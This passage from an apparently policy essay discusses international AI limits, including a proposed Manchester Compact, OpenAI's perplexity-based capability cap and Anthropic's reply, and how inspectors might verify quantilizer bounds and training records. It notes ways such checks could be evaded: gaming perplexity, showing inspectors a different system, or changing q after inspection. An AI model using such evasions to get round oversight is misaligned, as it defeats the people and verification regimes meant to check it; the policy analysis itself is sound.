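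Britain hopes to bring in more countries. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the UK Prime Minister's Office, proposes a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to pursue during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The United States and China, the two governments missing from Paris, both belong to the G20, so the compact could reach them. But a promise of human oversight would not limit the systems' aims, and China's proposed ban on autonomous weapons shows how little such promises can exclude.

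The most specific proposal came from a company, OpenAI. On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring this by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower scores.

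Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected the limit to push developers toward more reinforcement learning, since training by reward can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text.

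If Kaplan is right, this yardstick could select against the wrong designs, because perplexity measures something closer to knowledge than to how far a system pursues its goals. Scientist AI's predictor is built to predict accurately, so it might reach the limit early even though it pursues no goals in the world. A developer could keep an agent's perplexity above the limit and still train it by reward to pursue its goals as far as possible. The exchange is still useful because two close competitors have now discussed a common limit in public and one has published its numbers, although no agreement between them would bind a Chinese developer.

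### Whether outsiders could check a bounded aim

Brundage and Werner expect the United States and China to check each other's promises by tracking computing power. Like battleships, large data centers are expensive and take a long time to build, and they also use a great deal of electricity. But a limit on computing power would hold back careful and reckless designs alike, and it wouldn't reveal what any system was trying to do.

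They also recommend learning from the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The two governments had agreed in 1974 to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons but didn't trust each other's measurements. After comparing their instruments, they strengthened the verification rules and brought the treaty into force in 1990. This is an encouraging precedent for a bound with a set level, because the scientists had to measure an explosion's size, not just detect it.

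An inspector with full access could check some bounds quite easily. Suppose a government claims that its quantilizer uses q = 0.1, and the inspector knows both the human's distribution of actions and how the system ranks them. On average, one choice in ten should come from the top 1 percent of the distribution, whereas every choice would if q were really 0.01. At q = 0.1, ten such choices in a row would happen by chance once in ten billion times, so a short test could expose a false claim.

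Confirming that disasters were as rare as promised would take far longer. An inspector who wanted to be 95 percent confident that a system caused a disaster no more than once in 100,000 uses would have to watch about 300,000 uses without seeing a disaster. The government could also show the inspector one system and use another. And unlike a coded switch on a bomb, which is a physical part that someone has to remove, q may be a single number in a program, so an engineer could change it minutes after the inspector left.

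It might be easier to check how developers trained a system than how it behaves. An inspector who had Scientist AI's dataset, code and training records could repeat parts of the training and see whether the results matched. This could reveal that the model was trained with a forbidden reward for the later effects of its answers, which no conversation with it would expose. It wouldn't prove that the finished system was harmless, since someone could later put the predictor inside a program that acts on its answers.

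Such an inspection would require a government to show its rival some of its most valuable secrets. Li reports that Beijing was considering controls on model weights, training data and chip designs, and an inspector would need access to the weights and data. American developers would be just as reluctant to share theirs, since Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of copying its models. Neutral inspectors, or machines that checked the records without revealing them, might help if both governments trusted them.

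The more a state could gain by cheating on an agreement, the more inspection the agreement needs. President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty, partly because his advisers thought the weapons added little for a country that had nuclear weapons. An American government that expected bounded agents to shorten its lead by only a few days could likewise adopt them without inspecting anything in China. If it expected to lose half its lead, it would want to inspect Chinese training runs first, and neither government has offered to let the other inspect its training runs.
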